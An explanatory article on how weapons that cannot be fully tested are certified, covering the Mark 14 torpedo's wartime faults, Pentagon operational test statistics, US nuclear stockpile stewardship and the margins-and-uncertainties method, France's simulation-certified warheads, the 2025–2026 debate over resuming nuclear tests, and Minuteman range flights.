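# Verifying weapons that cannot be fully tested in their intended environment

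## Why can some weapons not be tested in full, and what does certifying them involve?

Armed forces normally test a weapon before issuing it, and for most equipment the test can be much like real use. Soldiers fire a rifle at targets and drive a truck over rough ground. But nobody can stage a nuclear war, a raid by hundreds of missiles or a battle against a capable navy to see whether the equipment works. Governments still rely on weapons meant for such conditions, and officials certify them, which means formally stating that a weapon is fit for a particular use. They base this judgment on partial tests, simulations and the records of past wars, so the certification's reliability depends on how well that evidence supports the claim.

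### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy failed at that step with its Mark 14 torpedo. The Mark 14 was the newest submarine torpedo in quantity production when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, had ostensibly certified it for combat. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, concludes that the Navy never tested the torpedo adequately before full production, and then needed 21 months of war to find and fix its three main faults.

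The torpedo carried a secret fuze, the Mark 6 exploder. Battleships of the period had an outer hull that absorbed torpedo hits, so the designers wanted a fuze that would sense the ship's magnetic field and set off the charge beneath the keel, where the blast could break the ship in two. A direct hit would also set off the charge. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the first trial was on 26 May 1926, when Newport staff fired two older Mark 10 torpedoes with the experimental exploder. The target was the hulk of the submarine L-8. One torpedo passed beneath it without exploding, according to a caption in the Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test*, and the other sank it. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* correctly counts this as a 50 per cent success rate, but one success in two shots is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true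 rate anywhere between about 1 and 99 per cent.

Cox (2017) writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that no production torpedo was tested against a real target before the war. Cost was a large part of the reason. A Mark 14 cost more than $10,000, according to *Hit Or Miss* in Invention & Technology, and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, wanted its practice rounds back. Practice torpedoes therefore carried an exercise head full of liquid, which they expelled at the end of the run so that they would float. Crews set them to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either one. An upward-facing camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and a run counted as a success if the torpedo passed beneath the ship.

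In the chapter *Torpedoes* of *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*, the bureau's own history, Rowland and Boyd explain how a depth error of about ten feet survived years of such trials. The bureau kept enlarging the explosive charge, from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of the more powerful Torpex, but did not update the exercise heads to match, so torpedoes tested on the range were no longer balanced like those used in the war. Designers had also moved the depth control towards the tail, where it did not respond properly to depth. The recorder that Newport used to check the depth also worked by water pressure, and the pressure where it sat on the torpedo's body differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth. The control and the recorder agreed because they erred in the same direction. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats several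 safeguards at once. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets as a cross-check, but when the net results differed from the recorder's readings, the staff discounted the nets. In 1938, half of a destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned off California, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The bureau's investigator blamed this largely on poor maintenance and rough handling.

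The faults emerged one at a time during the war. On 24 December 1941 the submarine Sargo fired twelve torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing, and the bureau at first blamed the captains. Cox notes that Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, with very little success, before anyone ran a proper check. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood's crews hung a fishing net in a bay at Albany, Australia, and fired Mark 14s into it from 850 yards. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* reports that one torpedo set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25 feet. The bureau rejected the result because of the torpedoes' trim, their balance in the water. Lockwood repeated the test, and on 1 August the bureau conceded a depth error of 10 feet.

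Crews now set their torpedoes to run shallower, and premature explosions became more common. The torpedoes had previously run too far below the ships for anyone to judge the magnetic exploder. On 9 April 1943 the Tunney fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers, and seven exploded before reaching their targets. On 24 June Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch off the magnetic feature.

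The contact mechanism was also faulty. The Tinosa fired eight torpedoes squarely at a stationary tanker from 850 yards, and her captain returned with convincing evidence of duds. Lockwood's staff then dropped ten dummy warheads from 90 feet onto a steel plate, and the Naval Submarine League reports that seven failed. In a square hit, the torpedo decelerated at about 500 times the force of gravity, which made the firing pin drag against its guide rails and strike the primer too weakly. A square hit was therefore more likely to fail than a glancing one. Submarines began to leave Pearl Harbor with redesigned pins at the end of September 1943.

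Cheap tests with a fishing net and a steel plate settled questions that hundreds of shots in combat had left open. In combat, a miss could also come from bad aim, and Rowland and Boyd add in the bureau's defence that reports from the fleet often contradicted one another. Each test isolated one part of how the weapon worked and supplied what testers call ground truth, a record of what actually happened that is independent of the system under test.

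### What stands in the way of a full test

The US Navy could have tested the Mark 14 torpedo in full. Japan fired live torpedoes at target ships between the world wars, and its torpedoes worked. The obstacle for American officials was cost, which still deters full testing wherever each trial destroys an expensive weapon. Other obstacles are harder to overcome by spending more.

Policy rules out some tests. The United States stopped exploding nuclear warheads in tests in 1992, but officials must still certify the warheads in its stockpile.

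For the remaining obstacles the best current inventory comes from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that oversees operational tests at the Pentagon and reports on them to the Secretary and to Congress. The Pentagon here means the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the test office's latest annual report, contains an example of each:

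- Danger. To learn whether a ship can stop an anti-ship missile at close quarters, somebody has to send one at a ship. The US Navy uses an unmanned vessel, the Self-Defense Test Ship, which is nearing the end of its service life and has to have a successor.
- Range size. American weapons and those of likely enemies now reach far beyond the airspace over the test ranges. The office wants overland flight corridors for long-range and hypersonic missiles (those that fly at more than five times the speed of sound).
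- Secrecy. Some trials would reveal too much in the open air. Part of the case for the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulated battlespace for aircraft, is that security forbids certain tests on the major ranges.
- The enemy. No opponent lends out its forces for a trial. The Navy has no mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and it is looking into the use of its own old submarines, shortly before they leave service, as targets that can move and react.

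An enemy will not cooperate in a weapons test, and even a perfect copy of an enemy submarine would lack the enemy's crew. Congress can ease other limits on testing by paying for a new test ship or persuading the aviation authorities to release some airspace.

### The tests that remain

Engineers run developmental tests during design to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. In operational tests, ordinary military users carry out realistic missions under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. A weapon can do well in developmental tests but badly in operational ones because its specification may leave out problems that its writers did not anticipate.

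A live fire test uses real munitions or approved stand-ins. Testers either attack a combat-loaded system to learn whether it and its crew survive, or fire the weapon at a realistic target to learn what damage it does. An end-to-end test covers every step from first detection or launch order to effect on the target. Because nothing exploded in the Navy's practice shots between the wars, they covered every step except the effect on the target.

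When testers cannot use the real enemy weapon, target or environment, they use a stand-in, called a surrogate, such as a drone that flies like a cruise missile. They also use simulations. Validation means checking how closely a model matches the real world for a stated use, which yields a measurement with an error attached. Accreditation is an official judgement that the error is tolerable and the model is good enough for that use. Pentagon rules require validation to come before accreditation.

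The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires a live fire programme to include a trial of the complete system, loaded for combat, unless the Secretary of Defense waives the trial because it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The programme must then instead use component tests, accredited models and, where appropriate, data from combat.

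### Testing, judging and deciding

Saying that a weapon "passed its tests" can obscure three separate steps, which different people carry out in the American system. First, each service's operational test agency, which reports directly to the head of the service, runs the trials, produces the data and writes its own evaluation. The test office then judges the testing and its results. Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing*, which reproduces an earlier version of the rules, lists the two opinions that the office's Director must give: whether the testing was adequate, and whether the results confirm that the "items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. Finally, an official called the milestone decision authority decides whether to produce or field the weapon.

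The test office can veto test plans for the programmes it oversees, because operational testing cannot begin until it approves the plan in writing. It has no veto over the weapon itself. Full-rate production must wait for the Director's report, but the decision authority only has to take the report into account. The second opinion also covers only what the testers tested, so conclusions about other conditions or a later version of the software need a further argument.

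At Newport, one station developed, built and checked torpedoes, and the bureau took its word. Present rules guard against this in several ways. For instance, the manufacturer's employees may take part in an operational test only in roles they would also fill when the system is in service. Separating the testing, the evaluation and the decision to field a weapon also helps people find out why a weapon failed. The data may have been bad, the evaluators may have read too much into good data, or a decision-maker may have fielded the weapon knowing that the evidence was thin, which can be the right choice in wartime.

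### From the test to the claim

In the broad sense, certifying a weapon means making a claim about how it will perform and arguing from evidence that the claim is true. Engineers call a written, structured version of this an assurance case. Writing the argument down lets other people challenge it. Pentagon documents often use "certification" more narrowly, for example to mean an approval of airworthiness.

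The claim for the Mark 14 torpedo was that it would run at the depth its crew had set, reach the ship and explode. The evidence was a large file of range logs from Newport. Nobody wrote out the argument connecting the two, but it depended on at least three premises: that the recorder showed the true depth, that a torpedo with an exercise head ran like one with a warhead, and that a torpedo which passed beneath a ship would have exploded there. The first two were false and the third was unreliable. Another thousand runs at Newport would not have tested any of them.

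Premises of this sort mostly assert that the test resembled the use in some respect. Five respects matter in nearly every case.

| What must match | What the Pentagon's rules ask for | A mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The article | The same parts, manufacturing processes and software as the weapon that troops will receive | The Mark 14's exercise head did not balance like its warhead |
| The users | Trained military operators | The manufacturer's engineers keep a system running during the trial |
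| The environment | The full range of natural and man-made conditions, including relevant extremes | A test plan leaves out arctic or tropical conditions |
| The enemy | Threats and targets like those expected during the system's life | No surrogate behaves like a diesel-electric submarine |
| The measure of success | Whether a unit with the system can carry out its mission | A torpedo that passed under the ship counted as a success |

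Every real test falls short on at least one row. The weapon can still be certified if someone has measured the gap. Once the Navy knew that the Mark 14 ran ten feet deeper than set, crews allowed for the error when they set the depth, and they got good results even before the bureau understood the cause. An unmeasured gap can undermine certification, and it does the most harm when the test instruments have the same error.

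### How often testing falls short

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 173 systems under oversight at the end of the fiscal year, in September 2025. The office assessed the adequacy of operational or live fire testing in 26 evaluations, and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. These proportions resemble those of the previous nine years. "Adequate" means that the testing could support an evaluation, and testing can be rated adequate even if the system has never faced anything like a full-scale war.

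The office traced the shortfalls to six causes:

- early fielding without any operational test beforehand
- test articles that differed from the fielded system
- failures in carrying out the test
- inadequate modelling and simulation
- too few data for rigorous analysis
- unrealistic conditions, owing to the limits of ranges or instruments

It did not count how many evaluations each cause affected. A count would have been useful because only the last cause clearly involves tests that the available ranges could not support. A programme that fields a system before testing it, or tests a version that troops will not receive, has usually made a choice about time and money, much as the Bureau of Ordnance did.

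The office published 28 evaluation reports on individual systems. In 10 of them, it had too little data from early testing or early fielding to fully assess effectiveness, suitability (whether troops can keep the system working in the field) or survivability, so it could only comment on progress.

DOT&E found 4 of the 11 systems it judged for effectiveness to be effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. It found 3 of 13 suitable, compared with 77 of 159, and 6 of 12 survivable, compared with 40 of 132. The effectiveness figures are weak evidence of a decline. If the older rate still held, four or fewer of eleven systems would be found effective by chance about one year in five. The eleven are also not a random sample, because they include only systems with enough data for a verdict.

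## How are nuclear warheads certified without a nuclear explosion?

The test office judged systems that had at least been switched on, sailed or fired, but the United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 23 September 1992, when it carried out the last of its 1,054 nuclear tests and began a moratorium. Its warheads have stayed in service and are ageing. The people who look after them have a fixed archive of old test results and must report every year whether the weapons remain safe and reliable.

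In 1993 Congress and the President directed the Department of Energy to set up what became the Stockpile Stewardship Program. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the department, has run it since 2000. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed part of the programme in 2009 and described the programme's aim as simulating what happens in a warhead with computer models and with experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

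Three laboratories assess US nuclear warheads every year. Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the nuclear explosive package, the part of the warhead that produces the nuclear explosion, and Sandia for most of the rest, such as the electronics that fire it. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* describes the procedure. Each warhead's design and engineering team analyses it, reviewers from inside and outside the laboratory criticise the analysis, and the laboratory's director approves the result. A separate group reviews the work for US Strategic Command, the headquarters that would use the weapons. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense then report to the President on the warheads' safety and reliability, and on whether the country needs to conduct a nuclear test.

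This is an improvement on Newport, where one station checked its own torpedoes, but nearly everyone who can judge the analysis has worked for one of the laboratories. The Strategic Command group, for example, includes retired weapon designers. The committee accepted reviewers with these ties because it found the necessary expertise almost nowhere else, and it recommended that the laboratories review one another's work more.

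### What the laboratories can still observe

Technicians withdraw a small sample of each warhead type every year, take the weapons apart and look for corrosion, cracks and other changes. If they find a change that might affect performance, the laboratory opens a formal investigation. Inspection is much more likely to reveal common defects than rare ones. With a sample of eleven, technicians have about a 69 per cent chance of finding a defect that affects one warhead in ten, and about a 10 per cent chance if it affects one in a hundred. Inspection also shows only a warhead's condition, so someone still has to work out whether a warhead in that condition would explode as intended.

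Engineers can often test directly whether the parts outside the nuclear package work. Sandia can run many of them under realistic conditions, and missile crews fly some of them on test flights with a non-nuclear assembly in place of the warhead. But according to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, Sandia cannot afford to test some components in statistically useful numbers, and it cannot reproduce the conditions they would face if another nuclear weapon exploded nearby.

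Scientists study the nuclear package's materials and processes separately. In subcritical experiments underground in Nevada, they use conventional explosives to shock nuclear material in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. They learn how the material behaves under great pressure and can compare old samples with new ones. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, physicists use a laser to heat and compress a tiny target, which lets them check their models of matter at extreme temperatures and pressures that conventional explosives cannot produce.

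The laser took much longer than planned to produce ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target. In 2005, the facility's staff hoped to reach ignition by 2010. That year, the physicist Douglas Eardley and other members of JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, warned the laboratories not to wait for ignition before checking their weapon models. The laser first produced ignition in December 2022, after the laboratories had completed many yearly assessments without it.

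Computer codes connect these partial observations by combining physical theory, measured properties of materials and the results of past explosions to predict how a whole warhead would perform. Scientists can compare these predictions with complete nuclear explosions only by using the archive of past tests, which is limited. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues note in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005) that instruments in many of the old tests recorded mainly overall results, such as the total energy released, and few of the intermediate steps.

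Agreement between a code and the archive is weaker evidence than it may seem, because scientists set the code's adjustable parameters, known as knobs, so that its output fits chosen test results. Two errors can then cancel each other when the code simulates those tests but not when it simulates an aged warhead. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* listed other weaknesses: the codes left out some physical processes and represented others crudely, some input data were imprecise, and no computer of the time could run the best models in enough detail. Livermore's El Capitan, the world's fastest computer in late 2024, was well over a thousand times as fast as the record holder of 2008. Faster computers reduce the errors caused by coarse calculation, but not those caused by physical processes missing from the model.

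### Margin and uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began to organise this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in 2006 that NNSA had endorsed QMU as the principal method for assessing and certifying warheads.

A warhead works through a series of steps, each of which must be strong enough to set off the next. The laboratories call the requirement at each step a performance gate. Eardley and colleagues explain the idea with a petrol engine. Any spark above a minimum strength ignites the fuel, which then releases about the same energy however strong the spark was. Just below that minimum, the fuel releases almost none, so engineers want to know how far above it they are.

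That distance is the margin, M, which is the best estimate of what a step delivers at the low end of its normal range minus the best estimate of what the next step needs. The uncertainty, U, is how far those two estimates could be wrong in the unfavourable direction. The National Academies' committee gives the example of an electrical part that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and a circuit that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. M is 150 − 100 = 50 volts, U is 10 + 5 = 15 volts, and the ratio M/U is 3.3.

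At any ratio above 1, the part should work even if both estimates are off by the full stated amount. The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because U is itself an estimate. Adding the two errors is cautious. If they are random and independent, engineers usually take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 11.2 volts here and raises the circuit's ratio to 4.5.

Ageing can reduce the margin and increase the uncertainty. Suppose one step in a hypothetical warhead has a margin of 10 units and an uncertainty of 4 when the warhead is new, so M/U is 2.5. Years later, a part has deteriorated and M has fallen to 7. U has risen to 5, because no explosive test ever included a part that old and scientists are less sure of their estimates. The ratio is now 1.4.

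The ratio has fallen by 44 per cent, but the warhead has not become 44 per cent less reliable. On the best estimate the step still clears its threshold by 7 units. If both errors were as bad as stated, it would clear it by 2 units, where the new warhead would have cleared it by 6. To turn the ratio into a chance of failure, one also has to know what U stands for:

| Meaning of U | Chance of failure when M/U = 2.5 | Chance of failure when M/U = 1.4 |
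|---|---|---|
| An absolute limit on the error | None | None |
| Two standard deviations of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 390 |
| One standard deviation of a normal distribution | 1 in 160 | 1 in 12 |
| The half-width, at half height, of a Lorentzian distribution, in which large errors are much more common | 1 in 8 | 1 in 5 |

The National Academies' committee found that in the 2007 assessment Los Alamos set U at two standard deviations, while Livermore and Sandia set it at one. Eardley and colleagues also define M differently, subtracting U before they take the ratio. By their definition, the invented warhead's ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.4. Nobody can compare two ratios without knowing how each laboratory calculated them.

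For a single warhead type and a fixed definition, a fall in M/U is a useful warning. The committee thought M/U worked best for tracking a weapon over time, for instance to decide when to replace an ageing part. Further experiments might bring U back down, while a new part or an altered design might raise M. Eardley and colleagues caution that a change made to raise M can also raise U, especially if scientists cannot gauge its effects without an explosive test. U can also rise even if the warhead has not changed, if somebody notices a source of error that earlier estimates left out.

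### How far the reviewers trusted the method

In their reviews, the JASON group called the method "highly promising" but unfinished, and the National Academies' committee called it "sound and valuable". Both groups said it could not certify a warhead by itself. Los Alamos used the method on one warhead, the W88, and as a result made two design changes that the laboratory expected to add margin.

Their main concern was U. Sandia could often measure how its parts varied. The two design laboratories obtained U from calculations, expert judgment or both. Los Alamos varied the inputs to its simulation of a given weapon and recorded how much the output changed. Livermore tried to build one model that would explain the test results of many different designs, so that it could estimate the model's error from the remaining disagreements with the tests.

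The committee objected that the laboratories had put too much effort into varying inputs. If a code leaves out an important process, varying its inputs will not show how much the omission matters. The ranges were also partly a matter of choice. In the work the committee saw, scientists treated every value in a range as equally likely, and varying more inputs would almost certainly have increased the estimated uncertainty.

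Scientists measure a model's error by comparing its predictions with experiments, and the result holds only for the experiments they have done. The committee saw no clear way to calculate how large the error would be in a new case, or even how similar the new case was to the old ones. The laboratories had to rely heavily on expert judgment to extend their test results to new cases, and the mathematics of M and U does not remove that step.

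Another limitation was that in 2007 the laboratories applied the method explicitly to only one performance measure for each warhead type, the one they assumed to be most important. They have had many years since then to extend the method, but much of the detail behind their assessments is secret.

The committee also showed why a single figure for reliability can mislead. Suppose that manufacturing varies, so that 90 per cent of warheads work and 10 per cent fail. A commander who assigns two warheads to a target has a 99 per cent chance that at least one works. Suppose instead that the warheads are practically identical, and scientists think there is a 90 per cent chance that all of them work and a 10 per cent chance that none do. Assigning more warheads to the target then leaves the chance of success at 90 per cent. Both stockpiles are "90 per cent reliable", but in the second a common-cause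 failure could disable the whole force. The committee recommended that the laboratories look into reporting the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

Nobody can calculate a margin, an uncertainty or their ratio for a failure that nobody has thought of. Eardley and colleagues concede that QMU cannot rule out a missed failure, but argue that such "unknown unknowns" should not paralyse the programme. The same objection applies to any alternative to explosive testing, they say, and designers by then understood nearly everything about the weapons at least qualitatively. The National Academies' committee was more worried about the method itself, warning that laboratories which applied QMU blindly could overlook or hide a failure mechanism, and that a change made to improve one margin could make another failure possible.

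Past surprises give a rough idea of the size of this risk. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, Eardley and colleagues estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American tests had surprised the experts, by producing either the wrong yield or a nuclear yield when nobody expected one. That is about 2 per cent, or 2.3 per cent using the official count of 1,054 tests. The group suggested that a historian from outside the weapons programme do a proper count.

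They thought that 2 per cent probably overstated the risk for the stockpile, since designers had tested and analysed the modern warheads more carefully than earlier ones. But the figure could also understate the risk, because today's experts no longer have regular explosive tests to correct their mistakes, and because the stockpile contains aged and refurbished devices, while the old tests involved new ones. So the 2 per cent is best taken as a reminder that experts were sometimes wrong even with full access to testing.

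### France's simulated warheads

France has introduced new warheads since it stopped nuclear testing, rather than only refurbishing old designs. It carried out its last six tests in the Pacific in 1995 and 1996, closed the site, and ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1998. Its Atomic Energy Commission then set up a simulation programme similar to the American one, with computer codes, X-ray machines that record non-nuclear explosive experiments, and a large laser, the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux. In 2009 a new air-launched warhead, the TNA, entered service. The commission presents it as the world's first warhead guaranteed by simulation, without a nuclear test of the finished weapon. A new submarine-launched warhead followed some years later.

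The laser cannot have contributed to the original case for the TNA, because its first experiments were in 2014. That case had to depend on codes, other experiments and the archive of France's 210 tests. French designers had prepared for this by using the final tests to try out a design concept they call robust, meaning that small variations have little effect on its performance. They based the new warheads on this concept. In terms of M and U, it provided a large margin, which the designers could check while nuclear tests were still possible.

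NNSA proposed something similar with its Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design with larger margins, but Congress refused to fund it for fiscal 2008. The National Academies' committee thought the laboratories could in principle certify such a warhead without explosive tests if it was close enough to designs they had already tested. The committee also asked them to find a way to measure closeness, which is the hard part. French experts judged their new warhead, the TNA, close enough, but nobody has exploded one to confirm that judgment.

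### Should the United States test again?

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "system tests" without nuclear explosions, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026 the State Department's top arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the administration was still assessing how to carry out the order. He did not rule out full-scale underground explosions, according to Air Force Times' *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*. In May Wright said the country had no need to resume explosive testing, but he and NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, acknowledged that the President could choose to do so, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026).

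Spending plans suggest that the moratorium on nuclear tests will continue. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) found no line for such tests in NNSA's budget request for fiscal 2027. The agency did set off an underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries' low-yield nuclear explosions, according to NNSA (2026). The moratorium therefore still holds, though there is no commitment to keep it.

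The technical case for testing starts from the weaknesses described above. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world and not only in computer models. NNSA itself warned in 2007 that many small changes would gradually move refurbished warheads away from the tested designs. The concern still applies, since the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2027 supports seven warhead modernisation programmes at once.

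The officials responsible for the stockpile reply that they have enough evidence. The commander of US nuclear forces supported the 2025–2026 certification and said he had been assured of "sufficient testing". David Beck, then the nominee to run NNSA's weapons programmes, told senators he knew of no technical reason to test, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Williams said at his confirmation hearing that he would "not advise" testing and would rely on the data from past explosions.

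Eardley and colleagues add that the archive was too small for confident statistics and would remain so even if testing resumed. Five successes in five new tests, for example, would be compatible at the 95 per cent level with a true success rate as low as 48 per cent. This argument is strong if the worry is variation between individual warheads, but much weaker if it is a fault shared by all warheads of a type, because a single explosion could then do much to settle the question for that type. The best technical argument for a test would therefore be a specific doubt about a shared fault that no other experiment could resolve, and the officials quoted here say they have no such doubt.

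Much of the case for testing concerns parity with Russia and China rather than reliability. The administration alleges that both countries secretly carried out explosive tests in 2019 and 2020, which they deny, and Williams (2026) repeated the charge against China in testimony to Congress. Supporters of parity conclude that the United States should not be the only one to refrain from testing. O'Brien held that it should refrain only if China and Russia would negotiate, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*.

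Critics answer that a return to testing would help rivals more than the United States. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. China has acknowledged only 45 tests, so a new test would add far more to its archive of test data than one would to the American archive. Very small explosions are hard to detect, but they would be of "limited value" to the American stockpile compared with the tools the United States already has, according to a National Research Council finding cited in a Hoover Institution analysis.

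Some politicians are less interested in conducting a test than in being ready to conduct one. Senator Deb Fischer, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on strategic forces, told an audience that she had "faith" in the laboratories' models but that it was "always good to be ready", according to ExchangeMonitor. NNSA must currently be able to conduct a test with limited instruments within 36 months. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants to cut that to six months. A quick explosion with few instruments would show that the United States can still set off a warhead, but it would give scientists little of the detailed data they need to correct their codes.

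## What can flights over a test range show about a missile's performance in war?

American policy rules out exploding the warhead, but crews can still fly the missile that carries it. The US Air Force has carried out about 300 routine launches of unarmed intercontinental missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Test Launch of Minuteman III ICBM* (2025). These launches use real missiles and ordinary crews, so they come closer to wartime use than anything the laboratories can do with a warhead. However, the missiles follow a route that they would not take in a war.

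### A routine test

Minuteman III missiles stand in silos around three bases, in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. For an operational test, the Air Force picks a missile at random from one of the three, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the force. Random selection prevents anyone from sending the best-kept missile. A developmental test uses a spare from storage, fitted with the new part engineers want to try, according to Breaking Defense.

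For the launch of 21 May 2025, maintenance crews partly dismantled a missile in Montana, trucked it to Vandenberg Space Force Base on the Californian coast and reassembled it there. Instead of an armed warhead, a test missile carries an unarmed reentry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead as it descends through the atmosphere. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Minuteman III test missile launches from Vandenberg*, the reentry vehicle contains a telemetry package, which radios measurements to the ground. Geoffroy's *Vandenberg successfully launches Minuteman III* describes another flight, in which the missile carried a test assembly from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

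A squadron in Nebraska prepares the targeting instructions, and missile crews from the operational bases launch the missile. The reentry vehicle flies about 4,200 miles to a target area near Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, where sensors track its descent. Engineers then compare the flight with what the missile should have done. Northern Sentry's *Glory Trip 255 underscores reliability of the Minuteman III ICBM* (2026) reports that the launch of 3 March 2026, which carried two reentry vehicles, took months to prepare and was scheduled years in advance.

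War would differ in at least five ways:

| | On the range | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Route | West from California to Kwajalein | North over the Arctic, for targets in Russia |
| Launch site | A test silo, after a long truck journey and reassembly | The missile's own silo, where it may have stood for years |
| Preparation | Months of work towards a known date | Minutes |
| Numbers fired | One | Possibly hundreds, close together |
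| Enemy action | None | Nuclear explosions near the silos, cyber attack, jamming and missile defences |

The Air Force has tried to test Minuteman missiles from their operational silos. In 1965 it launched one from a silo in South Dakota with enough fuel for about seven seconds of flight, and the launch worked. Further attempts in North Dakota in 1966 and 1968 failed. In 1974 it proposed full flights from Montana to the Pacific, which would have dropped spent rocket stages over inhabited states, and Congress refused. Since then, testers have had to assume that a missile that works after reassembly in California would also have worked in its original silo. But maintenance crews may unknowingly repair a fault while taking the missile apart.

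### Two flights with live warheads

On 6 May 1962 the submarine USS Ethan Allen, submerged in the Pacific, fired a Polaris missile with a live nuclear warhead towards a target area near Christmas Island. The warhead flew about 1,000 nautical miles and exploded in the air with a force of roughly 600 kilotons. The shot, code-named Frigate Bird, is the only American test of an operational long-range missile from launch to nuclear explosion. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which made a repeat illegal.

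China had not signed the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. On 27 October 1966 it fired a DF-2A missile with a live nuclear warhead about 900 kilometres across its own territory, and the warhead exploded over the Lop Nur test site with a yield of about 12 kilotons. China had no ocean range, so a failure in flight could have dropped a nuclear weapon on its own citizens. The flight showed that Chinese engineers could make a bomb small and sturdy enough for a missile, which foreign observers had doubted.

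Both were end-to-end tests, which can reveal problems that arise only when a missile carries its warhead, such as a fuze that cannot stand the vibration of launch. Engineers can test the missile and the warhead separately for years and still miss such a problem. Each test was a single shot, but it almost certainly ruled out any problem of this kind that affected every missile of the type.

The American Frigate Bird test fired only one missile, so it could not show how many of the others would work. Doubters also pointed out that technicians had modified the warhead for the test, and that the missile, Polaris, was not intercontinental. Ageing later created a larger difference between the new warhead that was tested and those carried on submarines. In the mid-1960s inspectors found corrosion in a safety mechanism inside warheads of the same family, and by some estimates it would have made as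 many as three-quarters of one version fail.

### Does accuracy on the range carry over?

A warhead can miss a city by a kilometre and still destroy it, but it has to land much closer to destroy a missile silo hardened against blast. *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, starts from this difference. Threatening retaliation does not require great accuracy, but a plan to destroy the other side's missiles before launch does. The dispute over range tests was therefore also about strategy.

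Inertial guidance lets a missile work out its position without any outside signal. Gyroscopes track direction and accelerometers measure changes in speed. An accelerometer cannot sense gravity, so the missile's computer must add gravity's effect from a stored model. Gravity varies slightly from place to place because the Earth is uneven. If the model is wrong by one part in 100,000 throughout five minutes of powered flight, the missile's velocity will be off by about three centimetres a second when the engines stop. Over the rest of a half-hour flight, that error can grow into a miss of tens of metres or more.

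The sceptics worried mainly that every missile flying the same route would have the same error. Engineers distinguish between scatter, the spread of shots around their average point of impact, and bias, the distance from that average point to the target. Engineers can use repeated flights to Kwajalein to find and correct the bias on that route, but no flight has shown them the bias on the way to a silo in Russia.

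An invented example shows how much bias matters. Suppose half of all warheads land within 100 metres of their average point of impact, with the usual bell-shaped scatter, and a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 200 metres. With no bias, one warhead has a 94 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and two have a chance of more than 99 per cent. With a bias of 200 metres, those chances fall to 41 and 66 per cent. Every warhead that follows the route has the same bias, so the loss applies to the whole attack.

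Senator Barry Goldwater, who favoured bombers, made the reliability and accuracy of missiles an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign, according to the reading-group notes *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse* (2007), which cite an essay by MacKenzie. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that nobody could know how accurate missiles would be in real conditions, so neither side could be highly confident in a first strike. By 1980 people on the political left had doubts too. The journalists Andrew and Alexander Cockburn argued in The New York Review of Books that talk of precision had a "sanitizing effect" on how people imagined nuclear war.

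The guidance engineers had a substantial reply, because they measured each source of error separately, in the gyroscopes, the accelerometers and the gravity model, and calculated their combined effect on any route, rather than assuming that the average miss on one route would apply to another. They then used flights over the range to check the calculation. Gravity over the Arctic could be measured from the orbits of satellites, which pass over it many times a day. The engineers could also point to early Minuteman flights from Florida over the Atlantic, since an error model that fits flights in two directions is more likely to fit a third.

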